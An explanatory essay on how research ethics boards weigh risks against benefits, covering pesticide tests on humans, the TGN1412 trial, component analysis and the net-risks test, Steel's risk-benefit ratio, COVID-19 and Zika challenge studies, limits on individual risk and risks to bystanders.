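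Boards don't always discuss these steps. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. Panels didn't address ways to reduce risk in 21% of the reviews of studies that carried more than minimal risk, and they didn't compare risks with benefits in half of all the reviews. These figures probably overstate the neglect, because some panels may have skipped a matter that the application had already dealt with. But the panels consistently discussed the consent form, and asked for changes to it in 88% of those cases.

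### Which benefits count

| Kind of benefit | In the reminder study | Does the board count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | Reminders help a patient stay in treatment | Yes, according to its probability |
| Incidental benefit of taking part | Extra check-ups and attention from staff | Usually not |
| Payment | $50 for each interview | Usually not |
| Social value | Other clinics learn whether reminders work | Yes |

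The texts don't clearly exclude payment from the benefits that count. The Common Rule refers to benefits to subjects without saying what kind. The Belmont Report lists economic harm among the possible harms and then mentions "the corresponding benefits", which on a plain reading would include money. Yet the Food and Drug Administration's guidance treats payment as a recruitment incentive, not a benefit. Resnik and Portier (2005) report in *Pesticide Testing on Human Subjects* that most agencies and commentators also refuse to count it.

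The usual reason for not counting payment as a benefit is that a sponsor could otherwise make any risk acceptable by paying more. The same reasoning applies to incidental benefits, since a sponsor could attach free dental care to a dangerous study. Payment does benefit the person who receives it, and critics can reply that society lets people take dangerous jobs for money, and that it is odd to count a lost job as a harm of research but not count payment as a benefit. However, the board's review is supposed to screen out bad studies before anyone offers them to people who badly need the money, and it couldn't do that if the money counted.

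### Pesticides and healthy volunteers

These exclusions mattered a great deal in the dispute over testing pesticides on people. The volunteers were healthy, and swallowing a pesticide could not improve their health. Their payment didn't count as a benefit either, so only the value of the knowledge could justify the risk.

Companies had run such tests since the 1960s, but a 1996 law gave them a new motive. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had previously set limits by starting from the exposure that caused no observable adverse effect in animals, usually rodents. It generally divided that figure by ten in case people are more sensitive than rodents, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The law required another factor of ten to protect children, unless data supported a smaller one. If a pesticide had no observable adverse effect on rodents at 10 milligrams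 per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram.

Some companies hoped to use human data to persuade the EPA to reduce the factor for differences between species. Removing that factor would raise the limit back to 0.1. Between 1996 and 2004, companies sent the agency 20 human studies. As Resnik and Portier point out, a law meant to protect children had encouraged companies to test toxic chemicals on people. In one study sponsored by Dow AgroSciences, college-age volunteers received $460 to swallow a pill containing the roach poison chlorpyrifos.

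The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, publicized the tests in 1998. In 2000, the EPA stopped accepting data from privately funded human tests until it had resolved the ethical questions. Environmental and public health groups wanted a permanent ban. Richard Wiles, the Environmental Working Group's vice president for research, said that the tests weren't designed to find a cure or produce a scientific advance. In 2004, the National Research Council recommended allowing such tests under strict conditions, including that they benefit public health or the environment.

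Resnik and Portier defended a narrower permission. They argued that the results could show that some pesticides need stricter limits, because people may be more than ten times as sensitive as rodents. The results could also help reduce exposures the EPA doesn't regulate, and show how well animal tests predict effects in people. But these benefits depend on studies being large enough to detect a difference, and on companies not hiding unwelcome findings.

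Resnik and Portier then asked whether researchers could get the knowledge some other way. If a pesticide is already in wide use, researchers can often measure it in farm workers' blood before and after a day in the fields. Such a study adds little risk because the workers face the exposure anyway. (It is slightly uncomfortable that counting only added risk makes the people with the highest exposure the easiest to study.) Resnik and Portier concluded that deliberate dosing is necessary only for pesticides that are not yet on the market, or that too few people use for a reliable field study.

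Resnik and Portier compared the risks of pesticide tests with those of early drug trials. In early drug trials, researchers usually raise the dose until volunteers can't tolerate it, whereas a pesticide test can stop at the first detectable effect, such as a change in a blood marker. Resnik and Portier would forbid any test that researchers expect to cause serious or irreversible harm, and would make the researchers prove that their test won't.

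Resnik and Portier's argument refutes the claim that no such study could ever be justified, but their conditions are hard to satisfy together. Dosing people is necessary only for new or little-used pesticides, which have the least human evidence of safety. Resnik and Portier also knew of no data on the long-term risks of brief, low-dose experiments. They didn't defend the studies that companies had already run, and accepted an analysis that at least six were scientifically and ethically flawed. The EPA did not adopt a complete ban. According to *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies*, the agency's pesticide program will consider human studies that the Common Rule doesn't directly cover only if they still conform to it.

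### The long-range effects clause

Resnik and Portier saw better safety limits as the main benefit of the pesticide tests. But the companies ran the tests to get limits relaxed, which would allow more public exposure to pesticide. A board may count the better limits as a benefit, but it is not supposed to count the extra exposure as a risk.

This is because a sentence after the reasonable-risk test in the Code of Federal Regulations says a board should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as research risks within its responsibility. The only example it gives is the research's possible effects on public policy. The regulations have no matching exclusion for long-range benefits, and one would be hard to write, because knowledge matters mostly for what people later do with it.

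Suppose psychologists want to learn which telephone scripts best persuade retired people to reveal their bank details. They recruit 200 volunteers, use fake accounts and explain everything afterward. The board may count the benefit of banks using the results to train their customers, but it should not count the risk that criminals could use them to rob people. A board might still argue that knowledge so useful to criminals isn't very important. The clause arguably allows this, since it excludes long-range effects only as risks, but it doesn't explain how to estimate those effects.

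The rule doesn't explain the clause. One likely reason is to protect academic freedom. Without the clause, a board could block a study of whether smaller police forces lead to more crime because its members disliked what politicians might do with the answer. Another likely reason is that the doctors, scientists and local residents on a board can estimate how often a lumbar puncture causes a headache, but have no special ability to predict how a finding will affect legislation in ten years.

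*Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* cites the clause in arguing for limits on the role of reviewers with a stake in a study's outcome. In Massachusetts, for example, a committee of the state health department reviews studies that use the state's cancer registry, and the results of a study of toxic exposures might oblige the department to act.

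Critics think boards miss the most serious harms if they look only at participants. *Beyond Research Ethics*, on research combining neuroscience and computing, warns that focusing on individual participants can obscure bigger ethical issues. Zivony, Kardosh and colleagues (2023), in *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science*, point out that the way researchers design, report and publicize studies can harm whole social groups. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* asks boards to assess the societal impact of portable brain scanners, which is close to what the clause tells them not to do.

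The case for the clause is strongest when the feared effect is political and remote. It is much weaker for the telephone scripts, because it is easy to see how a criminal would use the results. The clause treats both cases the same way. If it were applied to a frontier AI model, it could exclude many of the harms that most worry critics.

The clause doesn't strictly contradict the Belmont Report, which made longer-term benefits and risks the concern of society at large. So a board can ignore long-range effects if somebody else considers them. But the commission didn't name a body to do this, and the clause applies whether or not one exists.

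### Overstated benefits and missed hazards

A board depends heavily on estimates from the people who want to run the study, even for the effects it is allowed to consider. *Managing What You Can’t Measure* argues that boards must independently assess the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce, because investigators and sponsors are likely to be biased in favor of their research.

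There is some direct evidence of this bias. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators to predict the results of their own trials soon after registering them, and scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Giving a 90% chance to a result that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

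The investigators scored 0.25 when predicting whether their trials would achieve their main outcome, no better than if they had all answered 50%. They scored 0.52 when predicting whether the trials would finish on time, which is much worse than answering 50%. They were too optimistic about both. They were still somewhat able to tell which trials would succeed, so a board shouldn't ignore their forecasts, but it should probably adjust them toward the usual success rate in the field. Only about one in six of the investigators contacted replied, and those who did may not be typical.

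A hazard that nobody has noticed is a worse problem, because the board has no estimate to adjust. On March 13, 2006, doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that had not visibly harmed monkeys. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) reports that the six men given the drug had a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes, and that within a day all of them were critically ill with failing organs. They all survived, although one later lost parts of his fingers and toes.

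Both the British drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The safety margin was far larger than the factor of ten that the EPA used for differences between species, but it was based on tests in monkeys. Researchers later found that the relevant type of immune cell in these monkeys lacks the molecule that the antibody attaches to, so the monkeys could not have shown the same reaction.

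A committee could hardly have known that in 2006, but it could have noticed an unnecessary risk in the schedule. The staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone understood what was happening to the first. If the staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, the trial would have answered the same scientific question and probably spared the other five. The British government's expert group later recommended leaving time between volunteers in high-risk trials. It also said that researchers choosing a first dose should consider the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, and not rely only on the largest amount that seems harmless in animals.

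## Weighing the risks against the benefits

After listing a study's added risks and the benefits that count, a board must decide whether the risks are reasonable in relation to those benefits. The Common Rule contains no method for this, and boards reviewing similar facts often disagree.

### How much boards disagree

Shah and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, asked 188 IRB chairs to classify the risks of research procedures on children. For an allergy skin test, 23% of the chairs chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. A single blood draw was the only procedure that a majority (81%) considered minimal risk. The chairs also disagreed about benefits. About 60% counted extra psychological counseling as a direct benefit, and 10% counted payment,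 which most agencies think boards should ignore.

Rid, Emanuel and Wendler point out that under US regulations, a finding of minimal risk allows researchers to enroll healthy children and the board to use its faster review procedure. So a single reviewer at one institution could approve a skin-test study that the full board at another considered too risky for healthy children.

The chairs answered brief questions by telephone, and they might have agreed more after discussing a full application with their boards. But real reviews are inconsistent too. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* cites a study in which researchers wanted to give elderly patients and their doctors an information pamphlet and a questionnaire. Ethics review requirements for the study differed widely across 11 European countries, partly because national laws differ. *Protecting Vulnerable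 Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* reports a survey of 104 US boards about research on adults with impaired decision-making. Only 56% would always or very frequently require researchers to determine whether patients in intensive care could consent.

Boards may be least reliable when the risks are highest. *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation* cites a study in which board members became less confident in their assessments as the risks increased. One common explanation for the disagreement is that boards lack a structured method, though bioethicists have proposed several.

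### Component analysis and the net-risks test

Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed component analysis, which a US presidential commission on bioethics recommended in 2001. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) sets out its steps. The review board first divides the study into its separate procedures. It classes a procedure as therapeutic if there is reason to believe that it may directly benefit the participant, and as non-therapeutic otherwise. The board then judges each procedure separately, because the benefits of one cannot be used to justify the risks of another. Without that rule, researchers could add a dangerous biopsy to a trial of a promising drug and claim that the drug's benefits justified the biopsy's risks.

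A therapeutic procedure has to meet three conditions. The first is Benjamin Freedman's idea of clinical equipoise, which exists when expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better, even if individual doctors have strong preferences. Defenders of the SUPPORT trial, for example, could claim equipoise because nobody had shown which oxygen level was best. Second, the procedure must be consistent with competent medical care. Third, its risks must be reasonable in relation to the participant's own potential benefits.

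For a non-therapeutic procedure, researchers must minimize the risks as far as a sound study design allows, and the risks must be reasonable in relation to the knowledge the researchers expect to gain. If the participants are vulnerable, there is also a strict limit on the risk. The study passes only if every procedure in it passes.

In *Assessing research risks systematically*, David Wendler and Franklin Miller objected that the line between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures is unclear, and they proposed the net-risks test to replace component analysis. Under their test, the board treats every procedure the same way. After minimizing the risks, it considers whether the potential medical benefit to the participant makes up for them. If not, the excess is a net risk. It must be low enough, and the study's social value must justify it. Finally, the board adds up the net risks of all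 the procedures to make sure the total isn't excessive.

In *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, Wendler (2006) measures net risk against the participant's available alternatives, including no treatment. An experimental drug that helps patients can still carry a net risk if an existing drug would help them more.

Suppose a company wants to test a new nasal spray for hay fever on 200 adults. For two weeks in the pollen season, half use the spray and half use a placebo. Nobody may take the usual allergy tablets, which work fairly well. The researchers want a placebo group because pollen levels vary. If they compared the spray only with the tablets and everyone felt fine, they couldn't tell whether both treatments had worked or there had been little pollen. They also take a tiny tissue sample from inside each person's nose, which may cause a nosebleed.

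| Part of the trial | Component analysis | Net-risks test |
|---|---|---|
| Spray or placebo, without tablets | Fails, because experts agree that tablets are better than a placebo | Two weeks of untreated hay fever is a small net risk, so it passes if the knowledge is worth it |
| Tissue sample | Passes if the knowledge is worth a possible nosebleed | Passes if the knowledge is worth a possible nosebleed |
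| Whole trial | Reject | Approve, if two weeks of symptoms plus a nosebleed isn't excessive |

Component analysis probably still rules out the trial even if someone argues that a placebo isn't a therapy and so, like the tissue sample, only has to be reasonable in relation to the knowledge to be gained. *The Ottawa Statement* (2012), which recommends component analysis for trials that randomize whole groups, treats equipoise as uncertainty about how the two arms of a trial compare, and relabeling one arm doesn't create any uncertainty. But the fact that the verdict could depend on a label somewhat supports Wendler and Miller's complaint.

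The net-risks test gives the more sensible answer here, since adults can decide for themselves whether to accept two weeks of sneezing for a good cause. Equipoise matters more when people are seriously ill and trust their doctors to choose the best treatment. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (2026) notes that patients with a rapidly progressing cancer may not stay well enough to try several treatments in turn. If they receive an inferior treatment during a trial, they could lose their only chance at a better one. The net-risks test can also count this loss, but under that test, enough social value might justify it.

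Franklin Miller and Howard Brody hold that a trial without equipoise can be ethical if it avoids excessive risks and participants understand that they are volunteering for an experiment, not receiving personalized care. Insisting on equipoise could also block the first trials of some new treatments. The paper on heart xenotransplantation argues, for example, that early trials of pig hearts in people won't have equipoise.

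### The ideal social arbiter

Both methods leave the hardest step to the board's judgment. The board must decide whether a nosebleed is "reasonable" in relation to the knowledge (component analysis) or whether the knowledge "justifies" it (the net-risks test).

In 2011, Annette Rid and Wendler expanded the net-risks test into seven steps, which Bernabe and colleagues also describe. The board ensures that the study has enough social value and increases it where possible. It identifies the research procedures, reduces their risks and enhances their potential benefits to participants. It then determines which procedures carry a net risk, whether the benefits of other procedures in the study make up for that risk, and whether the study's social value justifies any net risk that remains. Under component analysis, a board may not count the benefits of other procedures. In the hay fever trial, a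 board following Rid and Wendler's steps could weigh the chance of relief from the spray against the nosebleed.

For the last step, Rid and Wendler ask the board to imagine an ideal social arbiter who is fully informed and impartial, considers everyone's claims fairly and treats like cases alike. The study's social value justifies its net risks if this arbiter would endorse the study, but not if the arbiter would oppose it or be indifferent.

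In *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* (2026), the bioethicist Robert Steel objects that this test describes a judge but not the standard the judge applies. He grants that it rules out favoritism and encourages boards to be consistent with other areas of social policy. An ideal arbiter would presumably get the right answer, but a board has no way to find out what that answer is. Steel suggests that, on the most charitable reading, the arbiter helps people sharpen their intuitions. This seems right, so two boards could imagine the arbiter conscientiously and still disagree about the allergy skin test.

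Bernabe and colleagues make a different criticism, which they apply to both component analysis and the net-risks test. They argue that these methods mix up four jobs: gathering the facts about risks and benefits, judging how much each one matters, finding ways to change them, and making the decision. They would leave the gathering of facts largely to the study's sponsor, because it has the experts. The board would judge how much the risks and benefits matter, assess proposals for reducing the risks, and decide. (Given how optimistic investigators are about their own trials, a board should be wary of relying on the sponsor's numbers.)

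To help boards judge, Bernabe and colleagues suggest scoring tables from decision theory. In their example, a board assigns weights to six factors and scores two psychiatric drugs on each. The weighted scores add up to 276 for the experimental drug and 296 for the standard one. If the board halves the weight on secondary psychological problems, both drugs score 256. Members who disagree about the drugs could then see that they disagree about how much those problems matter. But every factor in the example affects the patient taking the drug, so the table doesn't help a board compare a volunteer's headache with a benefit to strangers, which is the comparison Steel tries to make.

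### Steel's ratio

Steel proposes that boards take the phrase "risk-benefit ratio" literally:

Ratio = (probability × size of the harm, summed over all participants) ÷ (probability × size of the benefit, summed over everyone else)

The harms and benefits are effects on health. A study is proportionate if the ratio of harm to benefit is 1 or less, meaning that its expected benefit to other people is at least as large as its expected harm to participants. The calculation first subtracts each participant's benefits from the same participant's risks, and harms to society from benefits to society.

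The ratio is one of several requirements. Researchers must already have minimized the risks and maximized the benefits, the risk to each participant must be below a separate limit, and the participants must be consenting adults. Steel also sets aside studies that carry a net risk to society, which he thinks should not go ahead for reasons unrelated to proportionality.

Steel sets the maximum ratio of expected harm to expected benefit at 1. Above that, a study is expected to do more harm than good, and Steel thinks few people have values that would lead them to join it. Steel also rejects adding a safety margin, such as requiring a study to do four times as much good as harm. If informed adults offer to take a tolerable risk to give other people a slightly larger benefit, a board that turns them away overrides their choice and makes people worse off overall. Steel calls this "anti-beneficent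 paternalism," a term borrowed from Richard Chappell.

Steel argues that people who understood such a study might still volunteer for it, because people often have mixed motives for helping. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger could perhaps do more good by giving money to an effective charity, but most of these donors don't regret their choice, and many say they feel fulfilled and proud. He also cites a survey of people who volunteered for deliberate COVID-19 infection, in which 95.9% ranked helping others and potentially saving lives among their top three reasons, 8.9% included curiosity about the disease, and 4.1% included payment.

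### Internal and external proportionality

The survey supports Steel's argument less than he suggests. If nearly all of the volunteers mainly wanted to save lives, many might have lost interest on learning that the study would probably save none. Steel accepts that honest disclosure would put some people off and argues only that others could reasonably still want to join.

His threshold of 1 tests what he calls internal proportionality, whether a study's benefits justify its own risks. External proportionality is whether the study's ratio of expected benefit to expected harm is about as good as that of the alternatives. A study with a ratio of four has good internal proportionality, but poor external proportionality if the ratio for similar studies is eight.

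Steel thinks that both kinds are worth having but that boards should judge only the internal one. One reason is liberty. A volunteer whose mother had dementia may prefer a dementia study to a heart study that would do more good for the same risk. A foundation that raised money to fight one disease may even be obliged to spend it on that disease. If people may support worthwhile projects that aren't the best available, it is hard to see why a board should stop them.

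The other reason is practical. A board sees one application and knows little about competing studies, including those nobody has proposed yet. It can reject a mediocre study but can't order a better one, so the result may be no study at all. Large funders see many proposals and can move money from a weak study to a strong one, which makes them better judges of external proportionality. They are also deciding how to spend their own resources, whereas a board restricts what other people do.

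The practical argument is the stronger of the two. Studies sometimes compete for the same few patients, so letting one team run a mediocre trial can keep a better trial from recruiting.

### How an unlikely study can pass

A hypothetical study gives each of 100 volunteers a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If the study succeeds, it leads to a treatment that prevents 10% of deaths from a disease over ten years. The table counts only deaths and shows how likely success must be for the ratio to be 1.

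| Deaths from the disease each year | Deaths prevented if the study succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

The volunteers face the same danger in every row. The study of the common disease can pass even if it has almost no chance of success, because so many people might benefit.

Steel accepts this result. He expects most scientifically sound studies of widespread health problems to pass easily, so boards would rarely need to spend much time on internal proportionality. He answers the objection that this makes the requirement trivial by arguing that some studies could still fail, such as research on very rare diseases or on the workings of one local health system. He also argues that an easy test isn't necessarily a bad one. If better computer simulations made human trials much safer, nobody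 would raise the standard just so that a fair number of trials still failed.

Steel also answers the charge that adding up harms and benefits is utilitarian. Utilitarians believe that nothing else matters morally, whereas his ratio applies alongside requirements for consent, fair selection and a limit on each person's risk. That is a fair answer to the charge as stated, but it means that protecting participants depends mostly on those other requirements.

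The main alternative is to let sensible people weigh everything intuitively. Steel argues that relying on intuition leaves no way to explain why one judgment is right and another wrong, and makes bias hard to detect. Intuition is also unreliable for very small probabilities. Chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 trillion both feel like zero, but the difference is enormous if the event is a pandemic started by a laboratory.

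### Infecting volunteers with SARS-CoV-2

Steel developed the ratio in response to a dispute from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus to test vaccines faster. The volunteers would be healthy, perhaps aged 20 to 45, and live where they were likely to catch the virus anyway. That existing likelihood of infection reduces the risk that the study adds, for the same reason that field studies of farm workers add little risk.

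In Steel's view, the critics' best argument was that such a study was very unlikely to speed up a vaccine, so its benefits couldn't justify its risks. He tests this with rough numbers:

1. One estimate put a young, healthy volunteer's risk of death at 0.0025%. With 36 volunteers, the number in the study Britain eventually ran, the expected number of deaths is 0.0009.
2. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. Reducing that by 2% would have saved 300,000 lives.
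3. A 1 in 300 million chance of saving 300,000 lives is worth 0.001 lives in expectation.
4. Dividing 0.0009 by 0.001 gives a ratio of 0.9, so the study passes.

One in 300 million is roughly the chance of winning the Powerball lottery jackpot. Even if the benefits had to be fifty times the risks, the study would pass with a one in 30 million chance of reducing deaths by 10%. Steel doubts the critics meant that success was less likely than that.

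His arithmetic is right, but a board should be careful about relying on such small chances. The ratio uses net benefits, so if there were also a 1 in 300 million chance that the study would mislead vaccine developers and increase deaths by 2%, the expected benefit would be zero. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. The calculation is much more persuasive if the chance of success is, say, 1 in 10,000, because small errors then matter far less. The calculation also counts only deaths, as Steel says, although survivors can be harmed too.

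In early 2020, the British government's Vaccine Task Force commissioned a consortium to develop such studies, according to a talk by Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London reported in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The consortium aimed to study early immune responses and how the virus grows, try out diagnostic tests, and possibly evaluate vaccines. A specialist ethics committee approved the first study, which began infecting people in March 2021. Britain had started vaccinating the public about three months earlier, so the critics were right that the study would come too late to speed up the first vaccines.

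The researchers enrolled 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 who had never had COVID-19 or been vaccinated against it. They screened out people with known risk factors for severe illness and put a small dose of virus into each volunteer's nose. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days, could leave only after two clear swabs in a row, and came back for checks over the following year. *Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection* describes daily blood tests, breathing tests and heart recordings, and a chest scan on day five. Some volunteers also received the antiviral remdesivir as a precaution. The paper on memory reports six, while *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* reports ten.

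Killingley and colleagues reported in 2022 that 18 of the 34 volunteers in the analysis became infected. Most of the infected volunteers had mild to moderate symptoms, and 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell, but nobody had a serious adverse event. The paper on memory later reported that infected volunteers scored slightly lower on cognitive tests than uninfected ones for up to a year, although none reported lasting cognitive problems. A calculation that counts only deaths would leave out both the loss of smell and the lower test scores.

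A second study, *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), exposed adults who already had antibodies. These volunteers were hard to infect, even with doses up to 10,000 times as large as in the first study. This is good news about immunity, but it makes such studies less useful for testing vaccines, because researchers can't show that a vaccine prevents infection if hardly anyone in the comparison group gets infected.

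### A ceiling on the risk to one person

With enough beneficiaries, Steel's ratio could justify almost any risk to a participant. In *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, Segal and Wendler (2024) imagine a study in which ten competent adults each face a 50% risk of death, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. On average, five would die. The ratio would be 1 if success did as much good as preventing 50,000 deaths, which is possible for a common enough illness. Segal and Wendler think this study would be wrong whatever its social value, and most review committees agree that some risks are too high even for consenting adults.

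Yet most regulations, including the Common Rule, set no such ceiling. International guidance is stricter but sets no numerical limit. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (Nord‐Bronzyk, Young and colleagues, 2026) quotes 2016 guidelines that rule out some risks even for consenting adults in valuable research, and cites World Health Organization guidance against studies that pose serious or irreversible harm.

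David Resnik proposed the best-known limit for healthy volunteers, a 1% chance of serious harm such as death or permanent disability. He would allow slightly more if the research addressed a compelling public health or social problem. Steel's estimate of the risk of death in the SARS-CoV-2 study is 400 times lower than 1%, although Resnik's limit also covers other serious harms.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues find Resnik's reasoning opaque. They note that 1% is close to an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, about 1 in 95. But the risk from an ordinary car ride is at most about 1 in 300,000, so a ceiling based on driving could differ by a factor of about 3,000 depending on whether it covers one trip or a lifetime. They suggest that lifetime risks may be a fairer comparison, because people usually join a high-risk infection study only once. This seems too generous, because people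 who drive all their lives also benefit from driving throughout that time.

Others compare the risks of research with risks people take for someone else's sake. Segal and Wendler put the risk of death from donating a kidney at 0.03% to 0.06%, and from a kidney biopsy at 0.0125% to 0.3%. They conclude that if adults may consent to donation, they may also consent to a biopsy for research. According to Steel, Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe considered organ donation as a model but decided it doesn't fit, because a donor's sacrifice is much more likely to help somebody than a research participant's. Miller and Joffe reject any limit fixed in advance, but advise caution about exposing people to a substantial chance of serious harm when the benefits are so uncertain.

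Steel's more basic objection to these comparisons is that the acceptability of an activity shows that its level of risk can be acceptable, but doesn't show that higher levels are unacceptable. About 1.1 in every 1,000 cyclists are injured a year, and about 1.3 in every 1,000 basketball players. If basketball didn't exist, it would be a mistake to conclude that cycling's rate was the highest anyone could permissibly accept. Likewise, donating a kidney wouldn't become wrong if hospital infections made it slightly riskier.

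Another approach is to require a higher ratio of benefit to harm as the risk to each person rises. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues describe a proposal by Williams and colleagues, who would require at least as much expected benefit as harm in a low-risk study, 100 times as much in a medium-risk study, and 1,000 times as much in a high-risk study with a risk below 1%. Above 1%, the multiple is 1,000 times the square of the percentage risk, so a 10% risk of death requires 100,000 times as much expected benefit as harm.

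In Segal and Wendler's imaginary study, where the risk is 50%, the multiple would be 2.5 million. With five expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the study would have to save 125 billion lives if it succeeded. So a steep enough scale can work like a ceiling on risk in practice, even though it sets no fixed limit. Williams and colleagues offer their numbers to prompt discussion and don't claim they are the right ones.

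For now, the dispute is mostly about studies that researchers haven't tried. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite a review of 276 studies, published from 1980 to 2021, in which researchers deliberately infected more than 15,000 people. Researchers reported 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage.

### Is a ceiling paternalistic?

Some philosophers argue that any ceiling on risk is paternalistic. Society lets competent adults climb mountains and join the army, so it is unclear why a board should stop them from taking a similar risk to help cure a disease. Steel has argued elsewhere that protecting people from a bad choice can't justify a ceiling, and his 2026 paper assumes one only for the sake of argument. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues point out that this objection could also rule out the proportionality requirement, because if it is wrong to overrule volunteers about the size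 of a risk, it may also be wrong to overrule them about whether the benefits are worth it.

One common answer is that a terrible outcome would destroy public trust in research. Segal and Wendler reject this because, on that view, a very dangerous study would be more acceptable if researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted the public.

Segal and Wendler argue instead that consent has limits of its own. Consent makes it permissible to do things to people that would otherwise wrong them, such as entering their homes, but it can't make it permissible to enslave them or play Russian roulette with them. Segal and Wendler offer two explanations. The first is that people are better off without the power to authorize such treatment, because they make mistakes and would rarely gain anything from having it. The second is that respecting people means taking all of their important interests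 seriously, including their interest in staying alive, and not only their interest in making their own choices.

This explains why there could be a ceiling without treating volunteers as incompetent, but Segal and Wendler leave its level to the judgment of reasonable, informed people. They also have to explain why very dangerous sports are acceptable. They argue that skydivers and climbers get personal meaning from the danger that they couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas people who want to help others have many safer ways to do it.

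Steel replies to arguments of this type that, if enjoyment offsets a risk, it could be acceptable to parachute off a cliff for fun but wrong to make the same jump to save someone stranded at the bottom. This reply is hard to dismiss, but it has less force for research than for rescue, because the stranded person will probably die without help, while a study's benefits are uncertain and usually go to people nobody can identify yet.

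The public may also want lower limits on risk than experts do. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite surveys by Grimwade and colleagues in which experts on infection studies were more willing than members of the British public to let people take part, at every level of risk. A board made up mainly of experts might therefore set a limit that much of the public considers too high.

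## Counting the risks to people outside the study

The Common Rule requires a board to weigh the risks to subjects, but it has no clear provision for bystanders, people who aren't participants but whom the study may harm. Suppose a volunteer in an influenza study goes home too early and infects his grandmother. The rule neither required the board to count the risk to her nor barred it from doing so. The long-range effects clause doesn't settle the question, because it covers only what people later do with a study's findings, and she caught influenza from the study itself.

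*Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes the resulting dispute. Some writers question whether boards should consider risks to outsiders at all, since the regulations don't mention such risks. Others reply that researchers have a duty to avoid causing harm, so boards should address any risk to outsiders they can identify and prevent. For example, a study that changes something in a home may endanger people who live there but never enrolled.

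Data collected in a study can put people outside it at risk, and a board that considers only the participants would miss that risk. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* reports that one Latino participant worried that GPS tracking in studies could create legal trouble for undocumented people traveling with the person wearing the tracker.

### Protecting a participant's partner

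In some studies of possible HIV cures, researchers ask participants to stop taking their usual drugs to see whether the virus stays away. If it comes back, a participant can infect a sexual partner. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* introduces a case in which this happened. Researchers normally don't inform partners of the risk, and they don't always offer them preventive drugs or test them for infection. Unlike the participant, who may hope for a remission, the partner can't benefit from the interruption, so all of the partner's risk is net risk.

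*Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* concludes that asking participants' partners for consent is probably too difficult. Contacting partners can cause conflict in a relationship or reveal a relationship that somebody wants to keep private, and some partners are anonymous. In earlier trials of vaginal microbicides, policies requiring researchers to inform partners tended to deter people from taking part. Researchers can still tell participants about the risk to their partners, and one study suggests that participants took it seriously and changed their behavior.

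In *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, Eyal (2019) recommends a "low-hanging fruit" approach until ethicists are more certain what protection outsiders deserve. Offering participants' partners free preventive drugs is a plausible example, since it costs little and hardly anyone would object. This is sensible advice for reducing the risk, but a board also needs to know when the remaining risk is too high.

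### Infecting volunteers with Zika

In studies that deliberately infect people, the main danger to outsiders is that a volunteer infects them. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, researchers can reduce this risk to near zero by isolating volunteers while they are contagious, although this places a heavy burden on them. Researchers can instead accept some risk and monitor infections in the area, using genetic tests to check whether the study's strain has spread. Monitoring can't protect the first person infected, so it is a poor substitute for isolation if the disease is serious.

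Zika is unusually hard to contain by isolating people. It is mild in most healthy adults but can severely damage a fetus's brain, and it can remain in semen for months after a man recovers. Researchers could exclude pregnant women from a study and still harm the pregnancy of a volunteer's partner.

During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, US government scientists considered infecting volunteers to test vaccines. In 2017, an ethics panel led by Seema Shah concluded that such a study could be ethical in principle but would be premature. Its reasons included the risk to bystanders and the possibility that researchers might still be able to test vaccines on people exposed to the virus naturally, which made a deliberate infection study less valuable. When the epidemic faded, ordinary trials became impractical and the potential value of a deliberate infection study rose. Researchers at Johns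 Hopkins University later infected volunteers.

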